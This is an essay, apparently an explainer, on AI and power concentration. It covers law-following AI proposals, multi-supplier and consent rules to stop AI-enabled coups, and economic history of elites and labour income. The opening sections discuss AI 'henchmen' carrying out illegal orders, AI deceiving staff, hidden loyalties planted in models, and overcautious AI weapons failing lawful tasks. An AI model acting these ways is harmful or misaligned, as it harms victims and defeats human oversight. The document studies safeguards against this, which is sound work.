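O'Keefe and colleagues propose building *law-following AI*, which would serve its operator but refuse illegal orders, as a soldier can. It would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal orders. They call the alternative "AI henchmen", systems loyal only to whoever controls them.

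The proposal matters most in government, because the usual deterrents don't work on software. Human officials who break the law may go to prison or be sued. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, the prisoner couldn't sue it, since the relevant law covers only persons. The medical staff would not be liable because the system had deceived them, and some states are immune from such suits. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep AI systems out of certain government jobs unless they reliably follow the law.

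Proposals for law-following AI would give AI systems legal duties without the rights of a person. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a partial precedent in Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality. She is more doubtful that developers can make AI systems keep obeying the law.

Ignorance of the law is becoming less of an obstacle to AI models obeying it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But good grades do not show that a model will obey the law when its operator wants something else.

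The workshop, which brought more than 40 scholars to Cambridge, also discussed the danger of AI systems obeying the law too strictly. Many laws work tolerably because nobody enforces them perfectly. In war, a weapon with loose rules could kill civilians, but an overly cautious one might fail to fire on a lawful target and leave allied soldiers exposed. The participants disagreed about whether lawsuits could control private users of AI. Few disputed that the threat of lawsuits will deter a government's AI systems less than it deters human officials, so the case for the proposal is stronger for government use.

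President Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea shows how hard it could be for an AI system to judge whether an order is lawful. Yoon was the elected president, and the president can declare martial law in some circumstances. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule on the declaration, but an AI system guarding the National Assembly would have had to decide that night. Its designers could instruct it never to use force against a legislature or court when the law is in doubt, and that rule would probably have led it to act correctly in Seoul.

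Requiring AI systems to follow the law does not help once the law has changed. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The Nazis had arrested or intimidated many of the deputies, but an AI system built to follow the law would still have obeyed the laws his government then made. A human soldier may refuse an order that is legal but wicked. A law-following AI is therefore a better defence against a sudden illegal coup than against a leader who already controls the legislature and courts.

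### Several suppliers and several signatures

Anyone who can retrain or replace a law-following AI can also remove this safeguard. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend dividing control, partly by having governments buy military and other important systems from several suppliers.

Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of secretly gaining control of any one supplier's systems, independently of the others. If a single company supplies the whole army, the chance of controlling all of it is 10%. If three companies each supply a third, the chance of controlling at least two is

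3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

With three suppliers to try, the plotter's chance of controlling at least one rises to 27.1%. Using several suppliers therefore makes a successful coup less likely, but it may make a failed coup or a civil war more likely. It also helps less if all three suppliers build on the same underlying model, since one flaw or hidden loyalty could then affect the whole army.

This arrangement is best at stopping someone inside an AI company. A president with lawful authority over the whole army can give the same order to all three systems, so the systems also need limits on what one person can order.

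Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, but a less reassuring one than people often suppose. American launch crews work under a two-person rule, which guards against a rogue officer because no single officer can fire a missile. The rule does not guard against a rogue president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

Requiring a second person to approve an order protects more if the leader can't dismiss that person, as with a judge or an officer of the legislature. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Nixon had only to keep asking until someone agreed, though the public outcry did him great harm.

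For AI, the consent rule should cover changes to a system as well as orders to it. If a president needs a judge's consent to send automated troops into the capital but can change the troops' instructions alone, the president can delete the requirement. Requiring consent for both would slow some decisions, which matters if missiles are on their way, but a change in whom the army's AI systems obey can nearly always wait a day.

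## Why do elites keep their advantages after the rules change?

A rule that makes a president get a judge's consent reduces the president's legal (de jure) power. It doesn't take away the president's money, allies or loyal officials, which the president may use to install a friendlier judge. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) built a mathematical model of this kind of response in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* to explain why some major political reforms changed economic life so little. Slavery ended in the US South in 1865 and Spanish rule ended in most of Latin America by the 1820s, yet large landowners kept control of land and labour in both places for generations.

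### Landowners, workers and the prize

The model has a small elite and a much larger group of citizens. Each year, whichever group has more power chooses either a competitive or a repressive labour market. In a competitive market, employers bid for workers until wages equal the full value of what workers produce. In a repressive one, the elite holds wages down, for example with laws that stop workers from leaving an employer. Repression may also reduce output.

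Suppose 10 landowners employ 1,000 workers, and each worker produces 10 units a year. In a competitive market, each worker earns 10 units and the landowners make no profit. If repression wastes 10% of output and leaves the workers 60% of the rest, each worker earns 5.4 units, a loss of 4.6, and each landowner gains 360.

With so much more at stake for each of them, only the landowners spend money on politics. This is Olson's argument about small groups again. The workers still have some power, because they sometimes manage to strike or revolt together, but nobody can predict how well they will organise in a given year. The two sides' power is

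elite's power = φ × total elite spending

citizens' power = ω, plus η in a democracy

Here φ is how much power a unit of spending buys, whether on lobbying, bribes or armed gangs. The citizens' success at organising, ω, varies at random from year to year. Their legal advantage in a democracy is η, which for AI could be a new regulator's mandate. If the elite has at least as much power as the citizens, it chooses low wages and abolishes democracy for the following year. Otherwise the citizens choose a competitive market and democracy.

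### Why the elite spends just enough more

Let φ be 1 and let democracy give the citizens an advantage of 10 units. Suppose also that the chance of ω being below x is

F(x) = 1 − 0.753e^(−x/100)

for any x above about −28. Each landowner keeps spending until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

φ × f × (ΔR + βΔV) = 1

The left side is the benefit of that unit and the right side is its cost. The benefit depends on f, which is how much one more unit of power raises the elite's chance of winning. ΔR is what a landowner gains from winning this year, 360. ΔV is the value of starting next year without a democracy, which here saves each landowner 1 unit of spending. β discounts next year's benefits, by 10% in this example. Winning is therefore worth about 361 to each landowner, so each stops spending when another unit raises the chance of winning by only 1/361, or about 0.28 percentage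 points.

Without democracy, the landowners reach that point when they have spent 100 units between them, which gives them a 72% chance of winning. If the country becomes a democracy and they still spend 100, their chance drops to 69%. But another unit would now raise it by 0.31 percentage points, which is worth about 1.1 to each landowner and costs only 1. So they increase their spending to 110.

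| | No democracy | Democracy, same spending | Democracy, new spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total elite spending | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Citizens' legal advantage | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Elite's chance of winning | 72% | 69% | 72% |
| Value of one more unit to a landowner | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

In general, each of M elite members spends η/(φM) more in a democracy. In the example, each of the 10 landowners spends 10/(1 × 10) = 1 unit more, and their combined extra spending exactly cancels the citizens' 10-unit advantage.

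The cancellation is exact because victory is worth the same in both regimes. In either one, this year's winner chooses next year's regime. The country moves in and out of democracy, but low wages are equally likely with or without it, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call *invariance*. Democracy even makes the society slightly poorer, since the landowners spend 10 more units on politics and the workers gain nothing from it.

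### What invariance depends on

Exact cancellation needs several assumptions, and Acemoglu and Robinson discuss what follows without them.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Citizens greatly outnumber the elite | Citizens might be the ones who invest in politics |
| Elite spending works as well in a democracy as outside one | The elite makes up only part of its loss, and democracy tends to last |
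| Every unit of political spending costs the same | The elite makes up only part of its loss |
| Democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' power | The cancellation need not be exact |
| The distribution of ω has a single peak | The model may have several equilibria |
| Spending always pays for the elite | Democracy can become permanent |
| The constitution is as easy to change as the labour market | The elite can capture a democracy that survives |

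The least realistic assumption is probably that elite spending works as well in a democracy as outside one. A secret ballot makes it harder to buy votes, and a functioning police force makes it harder to use gangs. If democracy made each unit of spending 20% less effective in the example, the landowners would win 67% of the time in a democracy and 74% outside one, so the reform would help the workers, but less than its supporters might hope.

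An elite's power also depends on its size. If 20 landowners shared the same profits, each would gain only 180 from winning. Their total spending would fall from 100 units to about 31, and their chance of winning from 72% to 45%. Under other assumptions about costs, a larger elite might not be weaker, because the extra members could make up for each one contributing less. Still, the example gives a reason, apart from high prices, to worry that a small number of companies own most AI compute.

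Citizens are worse off when the elite cares more about the future. Such an elite spends more on the contest for control now, because a victory today makes next year's contest easier to win. Citizens benefit from anything that reduces the gain from control, such as workers' freedom to move to other jobs.

Surprisingly, a larger legal advantage for citizens makes elite control more likely as long as the elite still finds spending worthwhile, because the elite has more reason to avoid democracy. In the example, though, doubling the advantage to 20 units raises the landowners' chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the advantage is large enough, the elite may give up and democracy may become permanent. Which outcome occurs can depend on expectations, since a landowner who thinks the others will stop paying has less reason to pay.

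### Captured democracy

In the basic model, an elite that wins can abolish elections as easily as it can lower wages. Constitutions are usually harder to change than labour laws, so Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a case where the elite needs only a narrow win to set wages in a democracy but a much bigger one to end the democracy.

An elite that already rules can narrowly lose the contest over wages and still keep its regime. In a democracy, it needs a big win to get the old regime back, so extra spending is more likely to make a difference there. The elite may spend so much that wages are low more often in the democracy than under its own rule. Elections continue, possibly for a long time, but the economic rules mostly favour the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson call this *captured democracy*.

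Citizens might still prefer democracy even when the elite sets wages, because in the model they still choose the public services. If they value those services enough, they will defend a democracy that doesn't raise their pay. The AI equivalent might be a country with free elections and good schools where AI companies nearly always get the rules they want.

The result that the elite does better in a democracy than under its own rule depends on the assumed distribution of the citizens' success at organising. With other distributions, the elite may get its way in a democracy only some of the time. The model therefore shows how capture can coexist with real elections, but not how common this is.

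### The South after slavery

The US South is Acemoglu and Robinson's main example. Black men gained the vote after the Civil War, and landowners responded with intimidation, violence and lynching. They also influenced the law. Southern states passed vagrancy laws, which let the police arrest unemployed people, and anti-enticement laws, which punished employers for hiring away someone else's workers. Crop-lien laws gave landowners first claim on what their tenants grew. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution. The plantation economy, with its low wages and poor schooling, lasted until the middle of the twentieth century.

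Landowners offset only part of the effect of abolition, however. Freed people could move despite the new laws, so landowners had to offer them more than the cost of keeping a slave. Land prices in the Deep South had fallen 60% by 1870. The version of the model in which the elite makes up only part of its loss fits these facts better than exact invariance.

Individual slaveholding families recovered surprisingly well from emancipation. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) uses census records to follow white Southern families from before the Civil War until 1940. Enslaved people accounted for about half of the South's wealth in 1860, and only 21% of white households were slaveholders. Emancipation eliminated that wealth, almost everywhere without compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, median wealth among white Southern households fell by 38%,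 and wealth at the 90th percentile fell by 75%.

Ager and colleagues compared households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people, because comparing rich and poor families would mix the effect of emancipation with every other difference between them. In one approach, they linked household heads directly to the 1860 census of slaveholders. In the other, they compared families whose surname was usually associated with large slaveholdings in their county with families whose surname was not.

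The households with more enslaved people lost much more by 1870 than the comparison families did. Yet Ager and colleagues found that the sons of these households had almost caught up with the comparison families' sons by 1900, and that the grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

Marriage is a more likely explanation for the recovery than inherited skill. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families that had lost less, and these connections could help them find investors or office jobs. Inherited skill is a weaker explanation because running a slave plantation required different skills from bargaining with tenant farmers, and families also recovered in towns and in counties that grew little cotton. Ager and colleagues could not isolate how much each factor contributed, but they point to earlier research on an 1832 Georgia land lottery, whose winners did not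 pass their gains on to their children. A family's connections may therefore last longer than its money. However, evidence from the Cape Colony in southern Africa suggests that losing wealth can also affect the next generation, since the sons of slaveholders who received less compensation there lived shorter lives.

The comparison is between rich white families, so it can't show whether planters as a class kept their political power. It also leaves out the South's decline relative to the North. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, white Southern men passed on about a quarter of their losses to their sons.

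In the 1860s Congress had a chance to take land from former Confederates and give it to freed people. Politicians discussed the idea, which is the origin of the phrase "40 acres and a mule", but by 1866 the chance had gone and most landowners kept their land. The voting reform changed who could vote but left the planters with their land, the main source of their de facto power.

### Land and schooling in the Americas

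The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff argued in 1997 that colonial inequality explains much of why Latin America later fell behind the United States and Canada. Sugar was most profitable on large slave plantations, and Spanish colonists in Mexico and Peru could take land and labour from large native populations. Wheat in the northern colonies suited family farms. Small elites in the more unequal colonies kept land, votes and schooling to themselves, even after independence.

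Later figures fit this account. About 75% of rural household heads in the United States owned land in 1900, compared with about 2% in Mexico in 1910. Around 80% of Americans could read in 1870, compared with about 16% of Brazilians in 1872. But these countries also differed in climate, religion, law and much else, so the figures can't show that unequal land ownership caused poor schooling.

Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing places a few kilometres apart. The *mita* was a forced labour system that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 native communities had to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines, while communities on the other side of the *mita* boundary sent nobody. Dell concentrated on a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where the altitude and the ethnic mix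 were the same on both sides. Tax records from just before the *mita* began also showed no difference in prosperity.

Almost two centuries after the mita ended, it still seemed to affect the districts once subject to it. She estimated that it lowered household consumption there by about 25% in 2001 and raised the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points, in a region where 40% of children were stunted.

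The mita districts ended up worse off even though landowners were weaker there, which surprised people who expected the opposite. Spain had kept large estates out of these districts because it didn't want to compete with landowners for workers. In 1689 the mita districts had about 11 fewer estates each than districts outside. Landowners outside the boundary later lobbied successfully for roads, which small farmers still use. Inside it, Peru abolished communal land ownership after the mita ended but never gave peasants enforceable titles, which let new landowners take their land by fraud and violence.

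Dell therefore questions Engerman and Sokoloff's implicit comparison of Latin America with North America, where the law protected independent farmers' property. Peruvian peasants without a landlord were more likely to face a state that took their labour. For Dell, the important question is what limits elites' use of the state. A powerful private elite may even protect people from a worse government, though Dell doesn't suggest that the landowners meant to enrich others.

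### Are the patterns real?

Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other because they share weather, soil, roads and markets, so 100 neighbouring villages may provide only as much independent information as ten scattered ones. A study that treats them as 100 separate cases will overstate the certainty of its results. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) warned that this error could explain the very strong results of many studies that link modern outcomes to the distant past.

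In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, a fuller version of the same work, Conley and Kelly (2024) illustrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town a "historical" number and a "modern" one. Neighbouring towns had similar numbers, but the two sets were unrelated. A standard test should find a significant link between unrelated sets about 5% of the time, but it found one in 38% of the simulations.

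They then retested a leading result from each of 30 published studies, allowing for broad geographical trends and for similarity between neighbours. Only two remained significant at the usual 5% level. Those that did not included a famous result by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson on colonial institutions, and Dell's result on the mita. Dell's original p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the mita had no effect, was 0.001. It rose to 0.32 with a simple control for latitude and longitude, and to 0.19 under the full method.

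Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove any single study, and that an effect may exist even if the data can't measure it precisely. They retested Dell's result on household consumption, which comes from a survey of only about 1,500 households. Dell had already reported that this result was not significant in her most flexible test. Her evidence on height covers more than 100,000 children and held up somewhat better in the same test, but it also depends on comparing nearby districts. A lasting effect of the mita seems plausible, though its size is uncertain.

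Engerman and Sokoloff's argument is more exposed to the criticism than the study of slaveholders, because it compares a handful of countries in two very different parts of the world, while the study compares equally wealthy families within the South. The study has a different weakness, because families who put their money into slaves may have differed in other ways from those who bought land or shops.

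### Elites that lost

Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the South with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Parliament removed King James II and took a much larger part in government, and the reforms of the period also ended trading monopolies and other privileges. These changes shifted legal power and removed much of the income that the old elite could have used to regain it. Few people could vote, so those who benefited were mostly other rich men.

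Land reform in East Asia after the Second World War benefited people much further down the social hierarchy. In Japan, the American occupation had the government buy nearly all the land of absentee landlords and most of the land other landlords rented out, then sell it cheaply to the tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% to about 10%. Inflation soon made the landlords' compensation almost worthless. A 1949 law in South Korea limited farms to 3 hectares, and Taiwan began to break up larger rented holdings in 1953.

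Many landlords in these countries would have liked to resist, but the people in charge didn't depend on them. American officers ran Japan. Taiwan's government had just fled from mainland China with its own army, and its leaders owned little land on the island. All three governments also feared that poor tenants would turn to communism, as they had in China.

The Philippines shows what happened without that independence. It also faced a rural communist revolt, and in 1952 an American adviser who had worked on Japan's land reform recommended a similar one. But landowners were powerful in the Philippine Congress, and the law it passed in 1955 let a landlord keep up to 300 hectares.

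In the model's terms, the East Asian reforms reduced what landlords could gain from political control and took away the wealth they would have used to regain it. Abolition in the American South ended planters' wealth in enslaved people but left them their land. A similar lesson might apply to limiting the power of AI companies. Companies have more reason to influence a strong regulator, so its mandate will probably work better alongside limits on what money can buy in politics, or on what the companies gain from favorable rules.

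Some landlord families did well even after losing their land. Taiwan compensated landlords partly in shares of state companies, and Koo Chen-fu, from one of the island's richest landowning families, later ran one of those companies, Taiwan Cement. In China, where the communists took land without compensation and killed many landlords, Alberto Alesina and colleagues found in 2020 that the grandchildren of the old elite earned about 16% more than other people. These families, like those in the American South, seem to have passed on advantages other than property.

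Breaking one elite's power can also create a new elite. Acemoglu and Robinson note that new rulers in Bolivia, Mexico and much of Africa after independence copied the worst practices of the people they replaced. A state strong enough to take property from a powerful class can use the same strength against everyone else. An occupying army carried out land reform in Japan, a dictatorship carried it out in Taiwan, and a military government broke up Peru's large estates after 1969.

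Land leaves the government's control once tenants own it. Dell reports that in Peru, attempts at collective ownership had failed by the late 1970s, and individual farmers received much of the land. AI infrastructure is harder to share out. A government could give every citizen a share in a data centre, but whoever ran it would still decide which models it trained.

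## Who gains income when a new technology arrives?

A share in a data centre would at least bring its owner an income, but how much would depend on who collects the money AI saves. Suppose a translation agency charges $100 for a document. It pays a translator $60, spends $20 on other costs and keeps $20. An AI system then becomes able to do the translator's work for $5 of computing, which saves $55 per document.

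If only this agency has the system, it can keep charging $100 and raise its profit to $75. If every agency can use the system, competition pushes the price towards $45 and customers gain the $55 saving. If a single company supplies the system, that company can charge agencies almost $60 per document and take nearly all of the saving. The translator loses the $60 in every case.

Translators do better if the system only speeds up their work. Suppose a translator who used to finish one document a day now finishes two. The agency could keep paying $60 a day and halve its cost per document, or a strong union could raise the translator's pay to $90 a day. But if customers don't want more documents, the agency needs only half as many translators.

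Customers often collect most of the gain from a new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their inventions since the Second World War, because competitors copied the inventions and prices fell. But that is an average over many inventions, and cheaper translations do little to compensate a translator who has lost a job.

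### Machines that help and machines that replace

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology raises wages only when it makes an additional worker more valuable to employers, usually by creating new tasks for people, and when workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. American car factories met both conditions after the Second World War, when they needed many new kinds of worker and had strong unions. Medieval English peasants lacked that bargaining power, and landowners and the Church took much of what better mills and farming produced.

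Acemoglu and Johnson are especially critical of "so-so automation", which replaces people without doing the job much better. A self-checkout till replaces a cashier but saves the shop little, so it creates hardly any gain for anyone to share. They want developers to aim instead for "machine usefulness", technology that makes people more productive.

Carvalho admires Acemoglu and Johnson's book but thinks it assumes that AI will remain limited. They expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass unemployment. If AI could do nearly everything as well as a person, it could do the new tasks too, and workers could no longer bargain by withholding their labour.

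It is also hard to know in advance which machines will help workers. Cash machines took over a bank teller's main task, yet American banks employed more tellers in 2010 than in 1980, because the machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. A government trying in 1980 to discourage machines that replace people might well have discouraged cash machines.

### Enclosure and the ownership of land

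Land was the scarce input in eighteenth-century England, and its ownership changed along with how people farmed it. In many villages, each farmer owned strips scattered across large open fields. Villagers also had rights to graze animals, cut turf for fuel and dig stone on common land. *Enclosure* replaced these strips and common rights with compact private farms.

Enclosing a whole parish once required every landowner's agreement. From about 1750, landowners could instead ask Parliament for an act, and Parliament usually wanted the consent of those who held three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value. One person who owned that much could therefore outvote 50 smallholders.

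Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, compared parishes that Parliament enclosed between 1750 and 1830 with parishes it did not enclose. Parishes with more to gain were more likely to apply, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so they used differences in how often Parliament approved petitions from nearby parishes with similar political representation. Local members of Parliament checked each petition against a long list of legal requirements, so a parish's chance of success depended partly on who sat on the committee.

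They estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. It also raised the Gini coefficient of land values by 22 points, from an average of 0.74. (The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything.)

The 45% figure applies to parishes for which the chance of approval made a difference. Many others had already enclosed some of their land and had less to gain. Heldring and colleagues estimate that the average effect across all parishes is 75% to 78% lower, or around 10%.

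Smallholders lost out partly because enclosure was expensive. Surveys, lawyers, fences and roads cost at least £12 an acre on average. A farmer with 20 acres would have owed about £240, almost five times the farm's annual income. Farmers who couldn't borrow might have had to sell. A research brief from the Cato Institute reports that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure but did not change in unenclosed ones. People who had used the commons by custom but couldn't prove a right to do so might get nothing.

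Historians have found little corruption in how the commissioners divided the land. The commissioners held public meetings, heard claims and allowed appeals, but three families in Barton-upon-Humber still ended up with 63% of the parish.

The economic historian Robert Allen disputes the gain in output from enclosure. In 1982 he compared 231 farms that the writer Arthur Young had visited between 1768 and 1770, and found no significant difference in productivity between enclosed and open parishes. Heldring and colleagues reply that nobody knows how Young chose the farms, and that the comparison doesn't account for how parishes that chose to enclose may have differed from the rest. Landowners gained in either case, whether they took a large part of a real increase in output, as Heldring and colleagues' findings imply, or collected higher rents mostly at other people's expense, as Allen's imply.

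### Did wages fall behind in the Industrial Revolution?

Many people who left the countryside found work in industry, where wages rose slowly. Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose by 12%. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

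Allen explains both periods by the supply of capital. New machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. Business owners invested much of their profit. Once there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages grew along with output.

This account suggests that stagnant wages can start to rise without any change in policy, but in Britain they rose because the additional machines needed people to run them. If AI and robots could run themselves, more investment would not raise wages in the same way. Allen's model leaves out bargaining, although Parliament outlawed most trade unions between 1799 and 1824, which may also have held wages down.

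The figures are also disputed. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) used newer data to estimate that output per worker grew by about 38% between 1780 and 1840. Other economic historians have estimated that real wages rose by 35% or 46.5% over the same period, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data to the series Allen used.

His main objection concerns prices. Suppose a weaver earns 10 shillings a week while the price of cloth falls from 12 pence a yard to 10. The employer used to have to sell 10 yards of cloth to pay that wage and now has to sell 12. But if bread costs the same, the weaver can't buy any more of it. The price of cloth is the right one to use when calculating how an industry's income divides between workers and owners, but the price of bread matters more for how well the weaver lives.

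Allen lacked a good yearly index of the prices of everything Britain produced, so he used the cost of living to calculate workers' share of national income. He estimated that this share fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860. Crafts uses an index of output prices and finds that it rose slightly, to 60.2%. The share going to profits still grew, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

*Power and Progress* uses early industrial Britain as a warning. The period is doubtful evidence that machines reduce workers' share of income, because Crafts has the better measure of how income was divided. The warning is better supported on living standards, which rose slowly. Crafts attributes this mainly to slow productivity growth while the population was growing fast.

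### A technology can arrive without spreading

The gains from industry were also uneven across countries. Average income in Western countries (including Japan) was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) examined how much of this widening gap came from the spread of technology, using data on 25 inventions, from mechanised spindles to the internet, in 139 countries.

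They separated how long a technology takes to reach a country from how heavily the country eventually uses it. A country that got telephones 40 years late would still catch up if it ended up with as many per person as the United States, but a country that got them at once would stay behind if it never had more than half as many per person.

| | Average delay after invention | Average country's use, compared with the West |
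|---|---|---|
| Spindles (1779) | 130 years | 83% |
| Internet (1983) | 6 years | 47% |
| All 25 technologies | 42 years | 47% |

Delays in adopting new technologies have shortened everywhere, and fastest outside the West. But the gap between Western and other countries in how much they use those technologies has grown. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the two trends together account for about 75% of the growth in the income gap between these groups since 1820. Adoption delays mattered more in the nineteenth century, and differences in use mattered more in the twentieth.

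These estimates depend on a model of how technologies spread. Comin and Mestieri infer the delay from the shape of each country's adoption curve, and only 65% of the curves gave plausible and precise results. They don't try to explain why use diverged. Still, the main pattern held when they changed several of the model's assumptions.

If AI follows the same pattern, a poor country could have the latest open-weight model within months and still gain little from it. To benefit from the model, a hospital needs reliable electricity, digital records and staff who know what to do with the model's answers. When foreign companies own the data centres, part of the income also leaves the country.

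### Opening access by decree

Governments can speed up the spread of a technology by making its owner share it. In 1956 the United States settled an antitrust case against the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephone network, made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. The settlement required Bell to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without charge. These made up 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

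Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. The decree increased these citations by 17% over five years. Most of the rise came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations went up by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, older companies. Large companies could often get a licence from Bell without the decree, perhaps by offering their own patents in exchange.

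But innovation did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the government had sued over. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from its own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a newcomer could use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell to. In the published article, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) confirm that the increase in innovation lasted but was confined to other industries.

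The decree also barred Bell from entering those industries, so newcomers didn't have to compete with the inventor. This may have helped them as much as access to the patents did. Patent citations also don't show who earned the money, because they measure inventive activity.

A rule that made AI companies publish older models would resemble the Bell decree. It would probably help start-ups in fields such as medicine or farming, where AI companies don't control access to customers. It would be less help to a company that wanted to compete with a cloud provider, because the provider would still own the hardware.

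### What a falling labour share does

Free patents help people who run businesses, but most people live mainly on wages. AI's effect on their income depends on the *labour share*, the part of national income paid for work. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as shares, buildings and machines.

Suppose the top tenth of earners receive 40% of all labour income and 70% of all capital income. If the labour share is L,

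top tenth's share of all income = 0.4 × L + 0.7 × (1 − L)

The table shows what happens to every $100 of national income if the labour share falls from 55% to 20%.

| | Labour share 55% | Labour share 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth, from work | $22 | $8 |
| Top tenth, from capital | $31.50 | $56 |
| **Top tenth, total** | **$53.50** | **$64** |
| Everyone else, from work | $33 | $12 |
| Everyone else, from capital | $13.50 | $24 |
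| **Everyone else, total** | **$46.50** | **$36** |

The top tenth's share of income rises by only 10.5 percentage points, because well-paid people lose wages too. If the economy grew by 29%, the other nine tenths would have the same total income as before. But if all wages outside the top tenth fell by the same proportion, someone who lived on wages alone would regain their old income only if the economy grew to 2.75 times its size.

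The 40% and 70% are illustrative. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They expect AI ownership to be even more unequal. If the top tenth's share of capital income rose from 70% to 80% as the labour share fell, that group would receive 72% of all income.

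### If wealth decides who gets the AI workers

The arithmetic assumes that money once paid to workers simply joins the rest of capital income. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a contest for it. On the day transformative AI arrives, it takes over all human work. The wages continue, but they now go to whoever controls the AI workers, and households receive AI workers according to their wealth on that day:

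household's AI labour ∝ (household's wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At 0, every household gets the same amount. At 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. At higher values, the richest households get nearly all of the AI labour.

In the example above, the labour share stays at 55% and the top tenth holds 70% of the wealth. If everyone within each group is equally rich, the formula implies that the top tenth would receive 37% of all income when λ is 0, 70% when it is 1 and about 85% when it is 2.

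In the model, no household gets ahead of the others, because they all start with the same wealth. Each saves more in the hope of getting additional AI workers, but the others do the same, so they all spend less and end up with equal shares. The competition also raises interest rates, because a household that lends money wants compensation for giving up capital that could have won it AI labour. When λ is 1, the one-year interest rate starts at about 10% or 16%, depending on which forecast of AI progress households believe, compared with about 3% when λ is 0.

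Maresca admits that some results are extreme. Households initially save about 80% of everything the economy produces, which no real population would do. Most people probably don't share the forecasts.

The allocation rule matters more than the interest rates, and Maresca assumes it instead of deriving it. He also assumes a fixed amount of AI labour, so one household's gain must be another's loss. In reality, companies could run many more copies of an AI system if they had the hardware, and the price of AI labour would then fall. The model shows how people might behave if they expected wealth to decide who controls AI, but it gives no evidence that wealth will decide this.

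### Policies for sharing the income

Growiec and colleagues do let the amount of AI grow, and they find that in the long run almost none of the economy's income goes to AI software, whether AI automates some essential tasks or all of them. Income goes instead to whatever remains scarce once AI is abundant. If a town had unlimited free drivers but only 100 vans, for example, nearly all the income from deliveries would go to the owners of the vans.

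Under **partial automation**, human labour remains scarce because some essential tasks still need people. Inequality may rise, possibly for a long time, but then falls back towards its earlier level. Workers whose tasks AI can't do could earn far more than before, while others would earn no more than it would cost to have AI do the same job.

Under full automation, physical capital, such as chips and robots, is the scarce input. Its share of income approaches 100% and the labour share approaches zero. Income inequality then depends on who owns that capital.

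Based on these results, Growiec and colleagues rank policies in much the same order for both cases. Most of the policies fund a *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone. *Universal basic capital* instead gives everyone part ownership of companies or machines.

| Policy | Changes who owns capital? | Income inequality in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Yes | Lower |
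| Tax on capital or compute, paid out as basic income | No | Lower |
| Auctioned permits to build compute and robots, paid out as basic income | No | Lower |
| Tax on energy, land or consumption, paid out as basic income | No | Lower, but by less or less reliably |
| Tax on the use of AI models, paid out as basic income | No | Unchanged |

The tax on AI use fares worst because it falls on software, whose share of income shrinks. It could still help in the early years, when AI companies may earn a great deal. The ranking also depends on software becoming cheap. A company that controlled the only model good enough for some essential task could keep charging for its use. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave such market power out of their framework.

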